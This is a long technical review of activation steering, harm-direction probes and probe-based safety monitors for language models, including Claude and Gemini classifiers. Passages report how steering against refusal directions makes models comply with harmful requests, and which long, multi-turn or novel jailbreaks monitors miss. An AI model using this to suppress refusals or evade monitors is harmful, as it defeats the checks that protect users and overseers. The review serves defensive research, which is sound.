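As steering strength increased, Llama tended to give more safe answers but score lower on MMLU. Moderate steering removed many of the unsafe answers with no significant change in MMLU accuracy. Stronger steering removed the rest, with a drop in MMLU accuracy that Shah and colleagues plot and describe as minor. Qwen's MMLU accuracy stayed about the same as steering strength increased.

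The improvement in Llama is too large to be chance. If steering had no effect on safety, the 11 answers that changed would all go from unsafe to safe only about 0.05% of the time. However, finding no unsafe answers in 100 is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 3%. The JailbreakBench prompts are also direct requests that Llama usually handled safely without steering, so the "near elimination" of harmful output in the abstract refers to a change in 11 answers.

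The AutoDAN attack is a harder test and gives better evidence that steering is useful. With steering, the number of successful attacks on Llama fell from 188 to 100 out of 200. That drop is far larger than chance would produce, and Shah and colleagues had chosen the steering strength on other prompts. But half the attacks still worked, and they do not say whether AutoDAN evolved its prompts against the steered model or the original one. If it used the original, an attacker who could query the steered model would probably do better.

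Steering gave Qwen no protection from the attack. Shah and colleagues suggest that Llama may have a stronger concept of harmfulness than Qwen. Qwen's probes did recognise fewer HarmBench prompts, which supports this, but one of its five steered layers was layer 2, where probe accuracy may have been high by chance. Steering could also have made the attack take longer without changing its final success rate, if the attack had enough rounds to continue until it succeeded.

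Steering the residual stream gave no consistent gain in Llama. The share of safe answers varied widely with steering strength, and the best setting produced only about three more safe answers than no steering. Ablating the whole set of directions there did slightly better, with 94% of answers safe. This result fits poorly with the view that the dominant direction represents harm, because many other studies steer models successfully through the residual stream. But the two experiments used different directions and layers, so the activation site may not be the reason.

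### The problem of sign

The formula subtracts v, but the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the edit could push activations either away from harm or towards it. A researcher can choose the sign that gives v a positive dot product with the average probe, so that subtracting v moves activations away from harm. Shah and colleagues do not describe this step.

Each layer has its own decomposition, so the signs may also differ between layers. If the researchers left all five signs as the software returned them, and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, all five would agree only about 6% of the time. If they disagreed, the edit would push towards harm at some layers and away from it at others. This could also help explain why the residual stream, which has its own set of five signs, behaved so differently.

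Whether steering makes a model more or less safe usually depends on whether the direction is added or subtracted. In the usual pattern, which *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) describes, adding the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts promotes refusal and subtracting it encourages compliance. Maruyama and Pace found the same pattern in OLMo 3, though subtraction had the weaker effect. Vu and Nguyen rotated activations through a full circle in a plane containing a refusal direction. Their models refused along one arc and gave harmful answers along the opposite one.

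Subtracting the dominant direction made Llama safer. If that direction pointed towards harm and behaved like these other directions, subtracting it should have made Llama less safe. There are several possible explanations for this result.

The explanation that best fits other research is that v pointed away from harm at the layers that mattered most. Subtracting it would then have made requests look more harmful, and Llama would have refused more of them. If so, steering should also have made Llama refuse more harmless requests, which Shah and colleagues did not measure. The effect would also depend on the layer. Zhao and colleagues found that adding their harmfulness direction caused the most refusals at layer 9 in Llama 2 but around layer 13 in Qwen2, and did not always cause refusal.

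Alternatively, v may have pointed towards harm, and subtracting it may have changed what Llama treated as the topic of the request. The probes learned topic and wording as well as harmfulness, so a steered model might treat a question about making a weapon as one about metalwork and give a harmless answer. Llama Guard would label that answer safe even though the model had not refused.

Alternatively, Llama may need some activation along v to write harmful text. If the edit stayed on while the model wrote its answer, subtracting v could have suppressed harmful content directly. But in that case ablation should have helped more than it did, unless the rest of the network compensated for the lost signal.

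Finally, the direction may mainly reflect the style of CatQA questions. Steering strongly along it could then have made answers too vague, repetitive or irrelevant to contain anything dangerous.

Shah and colleagues' results rule out only two possibilities and leave all four explanations above open. Steering cannot have acted mainly by suppressing refusals, because Llama's answers would then have become less safe. It also cannot have broken the model completely at strengths where MMLU accuracy hardly changed, because a broken model would score about 25%, the rate for guessing among four options.

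Reversing the sign of α would help distinguish an effect on refusal from a general loss of quality. If subtracting v makes the model refuse and adding it makes the model comply, v affects refusal. If both make answers safer, the loss of quality is more likely. Counting the refusals among the steered answers would be even simpler.

### How well the evidence supports "near elimination"

Shah and colleagues chose the strength that did best on JailbreakBench and reported the result on the same prompts. The best of several noisy scores is usually too high. If they tried ten strengths, steering had no effect, and the scores varied as much as they would across fresh samples of 100 prompts, the best score would average about 94% when the true rate was 89%. Selection therefore can't explain Llama's 100%, but it could easily explain the peak of 92% in the residual stream and may account for some of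 Qwen's improvement. Choosing the strength on half the prompts and testing it on the other half would have avoided this problem.

The abstract's claim also combines results from different steering strengths. Llama's utility was unchanged at a strength that left some unsafe answers, but fell at the strength that removed them all.

A more serious weakness is that Llama Guard can label an answer safe even if it makes no sense or doesn't respond to the request. Shah and colleagues prompted it to check only whether the tested model's last message contains unsafe content in any of 11 categories, such as violent crimes, hate and privacy. The list has no category for disinformation, although JailbreakBench includes requests for it, so an answer that complied with such a request could count as safe both with and without steering.

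The choice of classifier can greatly change the measured rate of harmful answers. Vu and Nguyen steered models away from refusal on 104 AdvBench prompts and had two classifiers label the same answers. Llama Guard 3 labelled 99% of the answers harmful for both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, while the HarmBench classifier labelled 63% harmful for Gemma and 82% for Llama. Llama Guard was the stricter of the two, so there is no reason to think it favoured Shah and colleagues, but a second classifier could have given them a noticeably different result.

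Steering of this kind can also produce incoherent text. Vu and Nguyen measured perplexity while rotating activations in the plane spanned by each activation and the refusal direction, as Shah and colleagues' formula does. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity ranged from 1.6 to 62 depending on the angle, compared with 15 without steering, and changed by 12 on average between angles 10° apart. The models often wrote gibberish. When Vu and Nguyen used one fixed plane for all activations, perplexity peaked at 16 and changed by less than 1 between neighbouring angles. They edited every layer, so Shah and colleagues' edit at five layers may have done less damage. But MMLU is a poor check on coherence, because a model can choose the right option without being able to write a coherent paragraph.

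Steering can change a model's behaviour while leaving its knowledge score almost unchanged. In *The Pain Axis*, a 32-billion-parameter model answered 138 of 200 questions correctly when steered along the pain direction and 137 without steering, but the same steering made it choose harmful options over harmless ones.

Incoherent text may be less of a problem for the attack result, depending on how Shah and colleagues counted successes, which they do not explain. If they looked for stock refusal phrases, gibberish would have counted as a successful attack, so the drop to 50% would have to come from refusals. If they used Llama Guard, gibberish would have counted as a failed attack and could explain part of the drop.

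### The missing random direction

Shah and colleagues do not report how steering along a random direction affects safety. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the dominant direction and how much from disturbing five layers of the model.

A steering experiment in *The Pain Axis* shows why such a control is needed. It tests whether models steered along the pain direction seek relief, by comparing how often they press a button again after a press that took effect and after a sham press. The difference was 58 points with the pain direction and 52 points with a random direction. Without the random direction for comparison, the 58-point difference would have looked like strong evidence of relief-seeking. The paper concludes that the behaviour depends on whether steering is on, not on relief from pain.

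The effect of random directions on safety varies between studies. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in a random direction can raise compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Because the rate started at 0%, it could only rise, so this result does not show what random steering would do to a model that already gives 11 unsafe answers in 100. Vu and Nguyen found that rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. Their finding makes it less likely that an arbitrary rotation would have removed all of Llama's unsafe answers, although their rotation affected only activations that pointed towards the chosen direction.

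A random direction is also only a minimal control. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examines how vectors for traits such as openness and hallucination, which were not built to affect refusal, can interfere with safety. A better comparison for Shah and colleagues' direction would therefore be one that separates Alpaca prompts from harmless questions on one topic, because it would contain a similar difference in style.

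Shah and colleagues did steer Llama along random directions, but they used the resulting activations to train linear probes to detect steering. These probes also detected steering along the dominant direction, more accurately as the strength increased. Restoring a steered activation's length therefore doesn't make it look normal, which is another reason to check the quality of the steered text.

### Why steering can work where ablation does not

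Ablation can only remove the component along v that an activation already has. If an activation of length 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.02 with v, ablation turns it by about 1°, which is unlikely to affect later layers much. Steering with α = 2 turns it by 64°. If activations in Llama have only a small component along the dominant direction, ablation would do almost nothing, even if later layers respond strongly to larger components.

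Steering can also push an activation's component along the direction past zero. Suppose harmful prompts average 1 along a direction and harmless ones average −1. Ablation moves both averages to 0. Subtracting 2 moves the harmful average to −1, the usual average for harmless prompts, and subtracting 4 moves it to −3, beyond the values most prompts produce. The later layers may respond to such extreme values in ways never seen with ordinary prompts.

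Third, although Shah and colleagues edited the same number of layers in both experiments, only steering could counteract the parts of the model they did not edit. In the earlier example, ablating one attention block's output reduced the total along the dominant direction only from 11 to 10. If that output has length 5, strong steering can turn it to point along −v, so that it contributes −5 and reduces the total to 5. Five such layers could subtract up to 25 units.

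Vu and Nguyen's results show how much the effects of steering against a refusal direction and ablating it can differ. They tested each at every layer. The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful.

| Model | No edit | Steering | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4% | 99% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0% | 98% | 53% |
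| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0% | 99% | 4% |

In Llama, ablation changed nothing, although steering against the same direction removed every stock refusal. Tuning may explain part of this difference, since Vu and Nguyen searched for the best steering strengths and ablation has no strength to adjust. They also selected their direction automatically by its similarity to the directions from other layers. Wang and colleagues suppressed safety refusals in the same Llama model by ablating a single direction, so a better choice of direction might have removed much of the difference.

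Shah and colleagues' steering experiment suggests that later layers respond to large changes along the dominant direction, though the missing control leaves this uncertain. The experiment does not show that Llama relies on that direction when nobody is steering it, and the ablation results give little reason to think so. Steering along the direction may still help make a model safer, but its usefulness depends on what else it changes, including how the model treats harmless requests.

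## The cost to harmless requests and how selective steering lowers it

Shah and colleagues measured the side effects of steering only with MMLU, a test of factual questions with four answer options each. A high score does not show whether the steered model still answers harmless requests, writes readable prose or solves problems that take several steps.

In an example from *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), someone asks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company". Without steering, the model lists five sensible steps. When steered away from the self-awareness trait, it refuses. It also refuses when steered with a version of the vector optimised to reduce such side effects. MMLU contains no requests of this kind, so a model could refuse many of them without lowering its MMLU score.

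A fuller measurement needs several tests:

| What to measure | Typical test | Sign of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | XSTest: 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones | The model answers fewer of them |
| Coherence | Ratings of fluency and structure by another model; counts of repeated phrases | Lower ratings or more repetition |
| Open-ended quality | AlpacaEval: a judge compares steered and unsteered answers | The steered model wins less than 50% of comparisons |
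| Reasoning | GSM8K and MATH500: mathematics problems with several steps | Fewer correct final answers |
| Knowledge | MMLU and TriviaQA | Fewer correct answers |

### Side effects in two recent studies

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* covers six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The paper reports that MMLU and TriviaQA scores typically changed by less than 5% and concludes that steering preserves general ability.

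The detailed scores support this conclusion only weakly. MMLU accuracy changed by up to 8.5 points in the Llama model and 12.3 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it rose from 46.1% to 58.4%. But a Qwen model less than half the size scored 66.6% without steering, so the larger model's low starting score may be due to problems reading its answers. Gemma scored 22% with and without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing. Each of the four Qwen models had the same TriviaQA score, to one decimal place, at every setting, which would be surprising if steering had affected the answers at all.

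Over-refusal changed more clearly. In the Qwen models, steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased refusals of harmless prompts, while steering towards self-awareness reduced them. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights points partly along the refusal direction, and the one for self-awareness points partly against it. Removing the refusal component from each trait's vector reduced the average change in jailbreak success by only 11–25%, depending on the model. Steering along a harm direction that overlaps with refusal could also change over-refusal, which MMLU does not measure.

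*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares three ways of steering Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct towards honesty or compassion when its instructions demand the opposite. Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token. The other two methods edit a token only if its component ρ along the direction v̂ is below a threshold m:

target: x′ = x + (s − ρ)v̂

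mirror: x′ = x + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

The target method moves every such token to the same value s, while the mirror method moves each one in proportion to its distance from the threshold. With m = 0, s = 10 and α = 4, for example, a token at −0.1 moves by 10.1 under the target method but only 0.8 under the mirror method.

| Method | MMLU with honesty steering | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|
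| No steering | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Uniform | About 69% | About 75% |
| Target | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 78.9% | 82.1% |

Many neutral tokens in Llama were near or below the threshold for honesty steering, so the target method pushed ordinary text a long way towards honesty and lost 16 points. The same method preserved general ability in Qwen3.6-27B, so a threshold that works in one model may fail in another.

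Coherence ratings only slightly reflected this loss. The target method's answers in the honesty test scored 87 out of 100, compared with 95 for the unsteered model under honest instructions. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, in turn, cannot detect repetition in written answers. In ten-turn conversations, uniform steering for compassion raised the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer from about 4% to 18%. These experiments steered for honesty and compassion, so the losses may be larger or smaller for harm directions.

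### Why one direction is a poor remedy for over-refusal

If steering makes a model refuse too much, pushing it back along the refusal direction to correct this also weakens the refusals that developers want. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) explain why in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. They gave models ordinary tasks with alarming content, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?", and compared refusals of these tasks with refusals of harmful requests.

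In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, activations grouped mainly by task. Translation prompts that the model wrongly refused stayed in the translation group, shifted only slightly from those it answered. Harmful requests that it refused were shifted in a similar direction whatever the task. Maskey and colleagues conclude that refusals of harmful requests depend on a signal common to all tasks, whereas over-refusals arise within the model's representation of each task.

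They computed a separate direction for each task and measured how much of each set the single best direction captured.

| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

The contrast is large only in Llama, and noise may account for part of it. In the larger of the two datasets, all but one task produced fewer than 20 over-refusals, and small displacements estimated from so few examples will look less alike than they are.

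Ablating the direction for harmful refusals in Llama reduced over-refusals from 55% to 25%, but also reduced correct refusals from 65% to 20%. Steering with a separate correction for each task eliminated over-refusals and reduced correct refusals only to 30%. Ablation therefore removed 1.5 points of correct refusals for each point of over-refusals, compared with 0.6 points for task-specific steering. Both methods removed more than half of the correct refusals, and the results come from single runs on small samples.

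### Steering only when a detector fires

Selective steering tries to avoid the problem by leaving most harmless requests alone. Conditional activation steering (CAST), introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), uses one vector to detect harmful requests and another to make the model refuse them. It works as follows:

1. The developer computes a condition vector c from pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, and a refusal vector v from refusing and compliant answers.
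2. The developer tries different layers and thresholds on labelled prompts and keeps the combination that best separates harmful from harmless. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes limiting this search to the first 15 layers, or the first half of a shallower model.
3. While the model reads a new prompt, the program computes the cosine similarity between the activation at the chosen layer and c.
4. If the similarity is on the harmful side of the threshold, the program adds v for every token that the model then writes. Otherwise it changes nothing.

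The program checks only the prompt, so it can't respond to harm that first appears in the answer. *PatchBench* (2026) isolates the check's effect by comparing steering with and without it, using the same refusal vector at the same strength.

CAST's detector can fail badly on harmless prompts that differ from its safe examples, which are Alpaca's everyday instructions. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that CAST reduced accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 to 0% in every model tested. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most mathematics problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused them. As with the harm probes, good performance on familiar prompts did not guarantee that the detector had learned to recognise harm.

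### Adapting the push to the request

A detector with a threshold either applies the full push or none. In *AdaSteer* (2025), the strength depends on where a request's activation lies along a rejection direction and a harmfulness direction:

x′ = x + λᵣvᵣ + λ_c v_c

Here vᵣ promotes refusal and v_c promotes compliance, and the program calculates how strongly to apply each one for every request. It pushes jailbreaks strongly towards refusal and only a little towards compliance. Harmless requests get a weaker push towards refusal and a stronger push towards compliance that counteracts it. Replacing v_c with the reverse of vᵣ defended against jailbreaks about as well but reduced utility. This fits the evidence that harmfulness and refusal are partly separate.

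AlphaSteer instead replaces the fixed vector with a matrix designed to have almost no effect on harmless activations:

x′ = x + λAPx

P is a projection that removes everything in the span of a set of harmless activations. If those activations are the columns of a matrix X, then PX = 0, so APX = 0 whatever A is. This leaves A free to serve the other goal, which is to turn each harmful activation into a push along the refusal vector r. With harmful activations as the columns of H, Z = PH, and R a matrix whose columns all equal r, the least-squares solution is

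A = RZᵀ(ZZᵀ + γI)⁻¹

where γ penalises large entries in A.

For example, suppose that all the harmless activations used to compute P lie along the first axis, so P keeps only the second coordinate. Let r be (1, 2) and the only harmful training activation be (3, 1). With λ = 1 and a negligible penalty, steering moves the harmful activation to (4, 3) and leaves a harmless activation at (5, 0) unchanged. But if an unfamiliar harmless prompt has an activation at (5, 0.5), steering adds half of r and moves it to (5.5, 1.5). The guarantee therefore covers only harmless prompts that resemble those used to compute P.

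The protection for harmless prompts is also only approximate in practice. A few thousand varied activations usually span all 4,096 dimensions of a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, which leaves nothing for P to keep. The developer must instead keep dimensions in which harmless activations are small but not zero. Keeping more dimensions makes harmful prompts easier to detect but increases the effect on harmless prompts.

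*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compares AlphaSteer with methods that adjust the steering strength separately for each token. The per-token methods had a better trade-off between steering effect and MMLU accuracy in all three models tested, and AlphaSteer's losses were most noticeable in Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method.

### Changing the form of a refusal

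In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) also try to make refusals more useful. They compute a refusal vector by taking activations for harmful prompts that the model refuses and subtracting those for harmful prompts that it answers. Both sets are harmful, so much of the harmful content cancels out. They steer on a new prompt only if the cosine similarity between this vector and the activation at the end of the prompt, averaged over all layers, is above zero.

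A second vector represents the difference between refusals that explain themselves and suggest an alternative, and refusals that do neither. The program gradually replaces the push towards refusal with a push along this second vector. At the i-th token of an answer with a maximum length of T, the strengths are

λ_ref = a(1 − √(i/T)) and λ_alt = b(1 + √(i/T))

In Llama, a is 1.5, b is 1 and T is 512. After 128 tokens, the push towards refusal has halved to 0.75 and the push towards an alternative has grown to 1.5.

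Kwon and colleagues compared ALTSTEER with CAST, AdaSteer and SafeSwitch, which uses a trained probe as its detector. They did not test AlphaSteer. The table shows refusals of harmful JailbreakBench requests, as judged by GPT-4o, and three measures of utility.

| Model | Method | Harmful requests refused | XSTest questions answered | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
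| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 93% | 93.6% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CAST | 100% | 87.6% | 37.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdaSteer | 96% | 94.4% | 50.0% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SafeSwitch | 100% | 78.8% | 48.0% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALTSTEER | 92% | 93.6% | 50.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 95% | 96.8% | 50.0% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CAST | 100% | 93.2% | 47.9% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdaSteer | 71% | 90.4% | 48.4% | 7.4% |
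| Qwen2.5-7B | SafeSwitch | 100% | 74.4% | 48.5% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALTSTEER | 93% | 95.2% | 51.1% | 83.2% |

No single test shows all the damage steering does to a model's handling of harmless requests. In Qwen, CAST lowered the AlpacaEval score by only two points but removed nearly all of the model's accuracy on GSM8K. SafeSwitch barely affected mathematics but made both models refuse many more harmless XSTest questions.

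CAST might do better with other settings. The paper that introduced it warns that it is highly sensitive to them, and developers of competing methods ran both tests of it on mathematics. AdaSteer worked much better in Llama than in Qwen, where it made the model refuse fewer harmful requests and fail most mathematics problems. Its developers designed it to resist jailbreaks, but these harmful requests were direct.

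ALTSTEER preserved utility best, but it did not make either model refuse more JailbreakBench requests. It mainly changed the content of the answers. Across four sets of harmful requests, the share of Llama's answers that offered an explanation or alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%. The share of those answers that also contained harmful information rose from 8.6% to 18.0%, or from about 2% to 13% of all answers. These figures exclude answers that simply complied, so they don't measure the total rate of harmful output.

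ALTSTEER's detector also limits what the method can prevent. The detector responds to a refusal signal, so ALTSTEER mostly steers requests that the model was already inclined to refuse. It does not steer harmful requests that produce no such signal.

### How many harmless requests a detector steers

Even an accurate detector will steer more harmless requests than harmful ones if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and the detector catches every harmful request but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it flags the harmful one and about ten harmless ones, so only about 9% of the requests it steers are harmful.

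In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, f the share of harmless requests flagged and r the share of harmful requests caught, the number of harmless requests steered for each harmful one is

(1 − p)f / (pr)

If the detector caught only half the harmful requests, the ratio in the example would double to 20.

The share of harmless requests among those ALTSTEER steers depends on how common harmful requests are. About 39% of the test prompts were harmful. In Llama, the detector caught 76.5% of these, and 95.9% of the prompts it flagged were harmful, which implies that it flagged 2.1% of the harmless prompts. If only 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, ALTSTEER would steer about 28 harmless requests for each harmful one. In Qwen, where the detector flagged about 0.6% of harmless prompts, the ratio would be 7 to 1.

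The false-alarm rate for ordinary conversation could be quite different. Judging by the sizes of the test sets, about 88% of the harmless prompts were probably mathematics problems, and the rest came from XSTest. If all the false alarms for Llama were on XSTest questions, the detector flagged about 18% of those questions.

A detector can still greatly reduce the number of wrong refusals. Suppose steering makes a model wrongly refuse 20% of the harmless requests it affects. Steering everything would cause about 200 wrong refusals per 1,000 harmless requests, whereas steering only the requests flagged by a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would cause about two. The true number would probably be higher, because the harmless requests a detector flags tend to be the ones that look most like harmful requests. Most users would never see a wrong refusal, but a nurse who often asks about overdoses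 could see one every day.

### Selective steering with many kinds of harm

Nobody appears to have combined any of these four methods with a harmfulness subspace built from many categories. In the tests described here, CAST and ALTSTEER each detect harmful requests with a single direction per layer, and AdaSteer uses two directions. AlphaSteer uses a subspace, but computes it from harmless activations.

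SafeSteer comes closer because it steers towards safe content, using a different direction for each category of harm. In Kwon and colleagues' comparison, it left Llama's refusal rate on JailbreakBench at 93% and reduced the share of alternatives containing harmful information from 8.6% to 3.0%. They report no utility results for it.

A developer could use Shah and colleagues' 55 probes as a detector, which would leave most mathematics problems unaffected but miss many harmful requests. The developer could also replace r in AlphaSteer's formula with the probes' dominant direction, choosing the sign that makes the output safer. This would limit the effect on harmless prompts like those used to compute P. But if the developer fitted A with CatQA questions and Alpaca prompts, the edit could respond to CatQA's style as well as to harm, so a harmless question beginning "How can I" might still trigger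 it.

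## Using harm directions to audit a model

Reading activations doesn't change what a model writes, so a harm direction could help an auditor even if steering along it proves unreliable. An auditor might use it to flag harmful requests, to show which words or kinds of harm triggered the flag, or to check whether a model's internals have changed since the last inspection. A direction that works for one of these tasks may fail at another. For example, a detector can rank requests well by picking up on their style, in which case an explanation of harm based on it would be wrong.

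### Detection when false alarms must be rare

Llorente-Saguer's tests on 12 small models also measured how many harmful prompts a detector catches when false alarms are rare. The test set had 670 harmful prompts from three sources and 750 harmless ones, 500 from Alpaca and 250 from XSTest. Llorente-Saguer first removed the final punctuation from every prompt, because the AdvBench prompts all ended in a full stop. A rule based only on the last character had separated them from the Alpaca prompts with an AUROC above 0.99.

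The study compares three directions fitted to the same 200 prompts: a difference in means, one optimised to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, and one that scores each prompt by the angle between the direction and the prompt's activation. It also covers four published detectors. WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are separate language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while Latent Guard uses the tested model's own activations.

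| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms | Expected from bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% | 96% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% | 89% |
| Optimised direction | 0.982 | 79.7% | 74% |
| Difference in means | 0.975 | 70.6% | 67% |
| Angle-based direction | 0.962 | 60.7% | 57% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% | 55% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% | 44% |

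Averaged over the 12 models, the AUROCs of the three directions differ by only 0.02, but their detection rates differ by 19 points. In individual models, AUROC fell as low as 0.90 and detection rates ranged from 36% to 89%.

AUROC hides such differences because it averages over every possible cutoff. If T(f) is the share of harmful prompts caught when a share f of harmless prompts raises a false alarm, then

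AUROC = ∫₀¹ T(f) df

False-alarm rates below 1% make up a hundredth of this range, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A detector that caught 30% of harmful prompts at every false-alarm rate up to 1%, and all of them at higher rates, would have an AUROC of 0.993. But if an operator could accept a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, the detector would miss 70% of harmful prompts.

Small differences in AUROC near 1 usually mean large differences in detection. Suppose that harmful and harmless scores follow two bell curves of equal width. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of harmful prompts caught is then

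T = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The last column of the table gives the results. The formula comes within six points of the measured rate for every detector except ShieldGemma, which did worse than expected because it gave some harmless XSTest questions high scores. When the harmless prompts came only from Alpaca, ShieldGemma caught 80–95% of harmful prompts, depending on their source. When they came only from XSTest, it caught 15–31%. A detection rate therefore means little unless the harmless prompts resemble the requests that the detector will receive.

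The measured rates are also imprecise. With 750 harmless prompts, a 1% false-alarm rate allows only seven or eight false alarms, so a few unusual prompts determine the cutoff. In one Qwen model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference-in-means detection rate ran from 50% to 76%. A test of this size cannot measure detection at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which a busy service may need.

Activation-based detection is fast. On one graphics card, Llorente-Saguer's method added about 4 milliseconds to a computation the model was already performing, while the separate language models took 50 to 90 milliseconds.

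### Two ways of reading the same activations

In the four chat models Llorente-Saguer tested, directions found by max pooling over the request's tokens were about 73° on average from those found at the last token of the chat template (a cosine similarity of 0.29), even with the same prompts and layer. Each direction still ranked prompts well on the other method's activations, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.996.

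When Llorente-Saguer then ablated the last-token direction and fitted a new direction to the max-pooled activations, the AUROC changed by at most 0.02. Each direction therefore detects harmful prompts without depending on the other, and high accuracy is no reason to call either one the model's representation of harm.

In a related test, Llorente-Saguer ablated the difference in means and fitted a new direction with the same pooling. AUROC fell from about 0.99 to 0.60 for max pooling without the chat template, and from 0.99 to 0.78 for the last token of the template. Shah and colleagues' second-round probes still reached 0.96 in Llama, but differences in method explain much of the gap. Llorente-Saguer removed the whole difference between the class averages, whereas ablating a probe's direction usually leaves part of it. The drop in AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the model concentrates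 its information about harm in one direction.

### Monitors for Claude and Gemini

Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a report on activation probes as monitors in January 2026. Anthropic's report, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), describes a system that screens conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As the model writes, a linear probe scores its activations. If the score passes a cutoff, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the conversation, and a weighted sum of both scores determines whether the system blocks the answer.

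Their training method avoids a weakness of Shah and colleagues' probes, which had to label even the opening "How" of a harmful question as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over the last 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ, and then weight the training error at each position t by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where the sum runs over all positions s and τ was 1 in their experiments. If a conversation had only two positions, with average scores of 2 and −2, the weights would be 0.98 and 0.02. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score at almost no cost, even if the conversation later turns harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages it.

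In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of queries to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. It needed 3.5% of the computing power of Anthropic's previous classifiers. A two-stage system without a probe needed 27.8% and refused slightly fewer queries (0.036%), so the probe's main benefit was saving computing power.

The evidence that the new system resists attacks better is limited. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous system. At the old rate, they would expect 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts and would find one or none about 12% of the time.

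Google DeepMind uses monitors to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on the inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash and report that their findings informed monitors now running in Gemini products. The table compares a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens, the more complex probe they selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify each request.

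| Test prompts | Error measured | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarms | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long requests | False alarms | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | Missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
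| Attacks over several turns | Missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New jailbreaks written by a model | Missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every long attack because it averages token scores, which dilutes the signal. If 100 tokens score +10 each and 900,000 others score −1 each, the average is about −1. The selected probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest, which in this example is +10. It also passes each activation through a small neural network first, so its results do not show what a single direction could achieve.

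Taking a maximum can also cause false alarms, because a long text has more places where the score could be high. When Kramár and colleagues used the highest running average of the linear probe's scores, the share of long attacks it missed fell to 1.7%, but the false alarm rate on ordinary long requests rose to 13.6%.

Running the selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language-model classifier. Sending the 8% of requests with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues say a 2025 Anthropic report had already found that a similar combination kept most of a language model's accuracy at little more than the cost of a probe. They also warn that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

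The two 2026 reports each focus on one area of misuse, and neither describes a harm subspace. In these areas, a monitor must distinguish attacks from similar but legitimate work, such as defending a network. A direction that separates many kinds of harm from everyday instructions might not make that distinction.

### Combining 55 probes

Shah and colleagues' combined classifier covers more kinds of harm by flagging a request if any of its 55 probes does. If n probes each flag a share f of harmless prompts, independently of one another, together they flag

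F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

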